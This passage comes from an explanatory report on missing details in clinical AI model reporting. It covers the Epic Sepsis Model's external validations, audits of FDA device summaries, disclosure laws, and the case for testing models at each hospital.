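| Expert check of eight items | 87 minutes on average | 18 points (4 to 32) in one small trial |
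| Language model | Minutes of computing, plus a person to confirm the answers | Not measured in the studies above |

Blanco's check took 87 minutes per manuscript, or about an hour for each additional item that authors reported. A journal with 1,000 such manuscripts a year would need 1,450 hours, most of a full-time job. Checking all 52 parts of TRIPOD+AI at the same speed would take more than nine hours per paper. The actual time would be shorter, because the expert has to read the paper only once, but the workload is still a good reason to check a short list. For diagnostic models, the list could include the reference standard, the pre-processing steps and whether the team split its data by patient.

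The amount of work also depends on when journals check. Journals did not publish 43% of the manuscripts that Ramirez and colleagues studied, so much of the work of checking during the first round of review goes to papers that the journal will reject. Checking only the papers that editors expect to accept would avoid this, but reviewers would then have to judge the science without the missing details.

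A language model could reduce the expert's work by listing possible omissions and quoting the relevant passage for every item it marks as reported. The expert would then check the quotations. This might reduce the work enough for specialist journals to use such checks, but a trial like Blanco's should test whether the approach makes published papers more complete.

In the reminder trials, authors left almost half of the items reviewers asked about unresolved, and the journals published the papers anyway. Ramirez and colleagues want journal staff to check that authors address each request. An editor could hold a paper until its authors either add the missing detail or state that they do not have it.

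## Missing information after models reach the clinic

Many of the models that hospitals buy never went through a journal, so no journal editor could require their developers to add missing details. Users of these models depend on what the developer tells its customers and what a regulator publishes. The best-known case is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

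### An alert in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off that the hospital chooses. Epic developed and tested the model, a form of logistic regression, on 405,000 patient visits.

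Epic disclosed how the model worked, but only to customers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that its customer website had accuracy figures and information on training. Epic's documents gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

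In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model, which 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were then using. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

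Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which about 840 involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The model caught 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Epic argued that the alert would probably have identified these patients, who might otherwise have been missed. That is a benefit, but it amounts to one patient in every 38 alerts. According to Fierce Healthcare's quotation from the paper, the model identified only 7% of the cases that clinicians missed. That wording is too harsh, because the 7% is 183 out of all 2,552 cases, including those that doctors treated promptly.

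### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, a co-author, explains the gap between claimed and measured accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted.

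The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal definition at 3 p.m. The order may raise the score soon after noon. If scores after the order count, the model seems to have predicted sepsis almost three hours early, although the doctor already suspected it. The blood-pressure model that used blood-pressure drugs as an input had a similar fault.

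Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap, since Epic's figures also came from other hospitals. But a customer could not interpret an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 without knowing what the model was predicting and when.

Epic's reply focused on the cut-off. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low value suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. This is reasonable advice about false alarms, but it does not address the AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off. A higher cut-off would also have missed more cases than the 1,709 missed at the lower one.

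*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the Epic sepsis model ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

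### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model, based on decision trees, that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) published the first test of the new model at several health systems, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They give Epic's own AUCs for it as 0.83 to 0.86, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic.

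The study followed 227,091 visits after the new model went live. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that cut-off | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
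| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the original at all four sites, where the original's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Each site had adjusted the new model to its own patients, so the study does not show how it performs without that adjustment.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against using first-hour scores without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%). A hospital unaware of this restriction would overestimate how many cases the alert catches.

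Even after local training, a sepsis model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested a vendor's locally trained model, which had an AUC of 0.89 under the definition used in training but performed worse under others.

### Public summaries of cleared devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the medical devices it clears. About 97% of AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not always require a new clinical study.

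Several teams have counted what the summaries contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

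| Detail in the summary | Lin and colleagues, 691 devices | Windecker and colleagues, 903 devices | Almarie and colleagues, 168 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 53% | 27% | Not counted |
| Sample size | 47% | No total given | Not counted |
| Sensitivity | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Specificity | 22% | 19% | 29% |
| Sex | 7% | 16% | 43% |
| Age | 5% | 13% | No total given |
| Race or ethnicity | 2% | Not counted | 15% |

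The demographic rows measure different things. Lin's and Windecker's teams looked for separate information on each group, such as accuracy for women, while Almarie's team accepted any figures on the patients' sex or race. The teams also differed in strictness. Lin's team could tell whether the data were retrospective or prospective in 305 of its 691 summaries. Windecker's team found a study design in only 246 of 903, although its list should include nearly all the devices in Lin's.

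Among the summaries that included a sample size, the median was 300 and the smallest was five. Windecker's team also found that in 218 summaries (24%) the company reported that it had done no clinical performance study, and in another 180 it did not report whether it had done one.

Reporting on patient groups has improved. Lin's team found that 2.5% of the older summaries included an assessment of bias between groups, compared with 19% of those from 2021 onward. Among the summaries that Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, the share with evidence on fairness, such as results for separate groups, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

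Those percentages are too high to describe AI devices as a whole. Salih's team calculated them after screening 1,105 summaries and dropping the 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Over the five years, 130 summaries had evidence on fairness, which is 25% of the remaining 519 but 12% of all 1,105.

### What the regulator may have seen

A summary is the company's short public account, and Lin's team notes that it may leave out information the company submitted to the FDA. Salih's team notes that a gap may mean the company either did not do the work or did not publish it. The audits therefore measure what a hospital can read and cannot show how well the FDA examined a product.

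AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports on a study that found external validation data in the FDA summaries of only two products (8.3%), but in journal articles for ten (41.7%). A buyer who searched the journals could have found the additional data, though a published article may describe a different version of the product.

The much-quoted figure of three in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is probably too low, although the number of devices tested on outcomes such as death or disability is still likely to be small. Abulibdeh's team linked only 34 devices to registered trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications, whereas Lin's team had already found journal research on 272 of its 691 devices. The difference probably arises because Abulibdeh's team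 counted trials whose registration numbers appeared in FDA summaries, then looked for articles about those trials.

Missing information might also be a warning sign of recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose summary did not say. After adjustment for other characteristics, the recall rate was 1.39 times as high when this information was missing as when a study was reported, but the 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) is also compatible with no difference. Products that combine software with hardware had a much higher recall rate, and many recalls concern faults such as a cracked handle, which an accuracy study would not have prevented.

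### What a hospital cannot work out

The heart-sound model's alarms would be right less often in general practice, where stenosis is rarer. The same calculation works for any model:

Share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × share ill) ÷ (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share well)

If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients and half of them are ill, it correctly flags 450 people and wrongly flags 50, so 90% of its positive results are right. If 2% are ill, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 ill people and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 others, so about 16% of its positive results are right.

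A hospital can do this calculation for its own patients only if it has both accuracy figures. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, 119 did not give both.

Suppose a company reports that 90% of its model's positive results were correct but not what share of the study patients had the disease. A hospital where 2% of patients have the disease could not tell what share of its own positive results to expect to be correct. If half the study patients were ill, the hospital's figure would be 16%. If only a tenth were ill, the model must have been far better at separating patients with the disease from those without it, and the hospital's figure would be 62%.

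Even fully reported performance figures may not apply at another hospital. If the sepsis model caught 60% of cases at a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, 23% of its alerts would be correct with MetroHealth's specificity and 7% with Michigan's. To tell which of the two it more closely resembles, the hospital would need details such as how ill their patients were and where in the hospital sepsis began.

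### What the law requires

Since the 1990s, companies applying for 510(k) clearance in the United States have had to provide either a public summary or a statement that they will supply safety and effectiveness information on request. If the application relies on clinical tests, the summary must discuss them briefly and, "where applicable", describe the subjects. There is no standard list of details to report for AI, such as the number of sites or the accuracy in each age group. In 2021 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice as nonbinding guidance.

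A separate federal rule covers models, such as Epic's, that come with certified health-record software. From 1 January 2025, it required developers to give users 31 details about each predictive model they supply, including its inputs, intended use, external validation and performance. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires companies to compile technical documentation and a clinical evaluation, but to publish a summary only for implants and the highest-risk devices. Windecker's team notes that the EU has no dedicated public list of AI devices like the FDA's, so outsiders could not easily repeat the American audits there.

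The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to keep detailed technical documentation for the authorities and give users instructions that state the system's accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Hospitals should learn more about the systems they buy once the duties apply, but independent researchers may still not see the technical documentation.

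### Sepsis models that stay in journals

Many sepsis models have been published, but few have been used in patient care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in intensive-care patients who already have sepsis. It excludes models that only detect sepsis, so it does not cover alerts like Epic's.

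| Evidence | Studies (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Data from MIMIC, the records of one Boston hospital | 69 |
| Explanation of which inputs mattered | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| External validation | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |
| High risk of bias | 45 |

A prospective evaluation runs the model on patients as they arrive, with whatever data staff have entered by then, while a retrospective one uses finished records that already include late laboratory results and corrections. The review also lists four retrospective studies with prospective validation, so the true count of prospective evaluations could be as high as seven, which is still fewer than one in ten.

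Models often performed worse on external data. One model for patients with sepsis and liver injury had an AUC of 0.88 on an older set of MIMIC records and 0.70 on eICU, a database from many American hospitals. Another, for patients with respiratory failure, fell from 0.81 on its training data to 0.71 on eICU. Teams that used only MIMIC could not have detected such a drop.

Better reporting would not supply this information, because a team can describe its work on MIMIC completely, and even share its code, without learning whether nurses enter the data in time or doctors act on the score. Epic's model, by contrast, was already running in hundreds of hospitals before anyone outside the company had tested it properly.

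### Whether local testing matters more

Some researchers conclude that hospitals should worry less about whether papers are complete and test each model on their own patients. The results for Epic's second model support this view. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's cut-off. Even a complete report from the developer could not have given Michigan the right cut-off. Each hospital also adjusts the model and so runs a slightly different version.

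A hospital can't properly test a sepsis model unless the developer discloses how it defined sepsis, which inputs reflect a doctor's own suspicions and when the scores are unreliable. Epic, for example, advises against using scores from the first hour, and a hospital that didn't know this would include them in its test. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for local tests. It also warned that complex models may be too hard for hospitals to check, in which case developers would have to publish more or provide code and data on request.

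Evaluating a sepsis model after launch is also difficult because its alerts may prompt doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis depends on those orders. The alerts could therefore help create the cases they seem to predict. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates at their four sites did not change noticeably. Running the model before launch without showing doctors its alerts avoids the problem, but many hospitals adopt such tools without any test.

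Small hospitals may have too few patients to estimate a model's sensitivity precisely. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 sepsis cases. Michigan recorded 1,345 in four months, but a hospital with 5,000 visits a year, 2% of them with sepsis, would need almost four years to reach 370, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

A large hospital should base its decision to use a model on local testing, which complete reporting makes possible. A small hospital has to rely more on results from elsewhere. It can use them only if the hospitals that did the testing describe their patients and report their definition of the disease and the cut-off they used.
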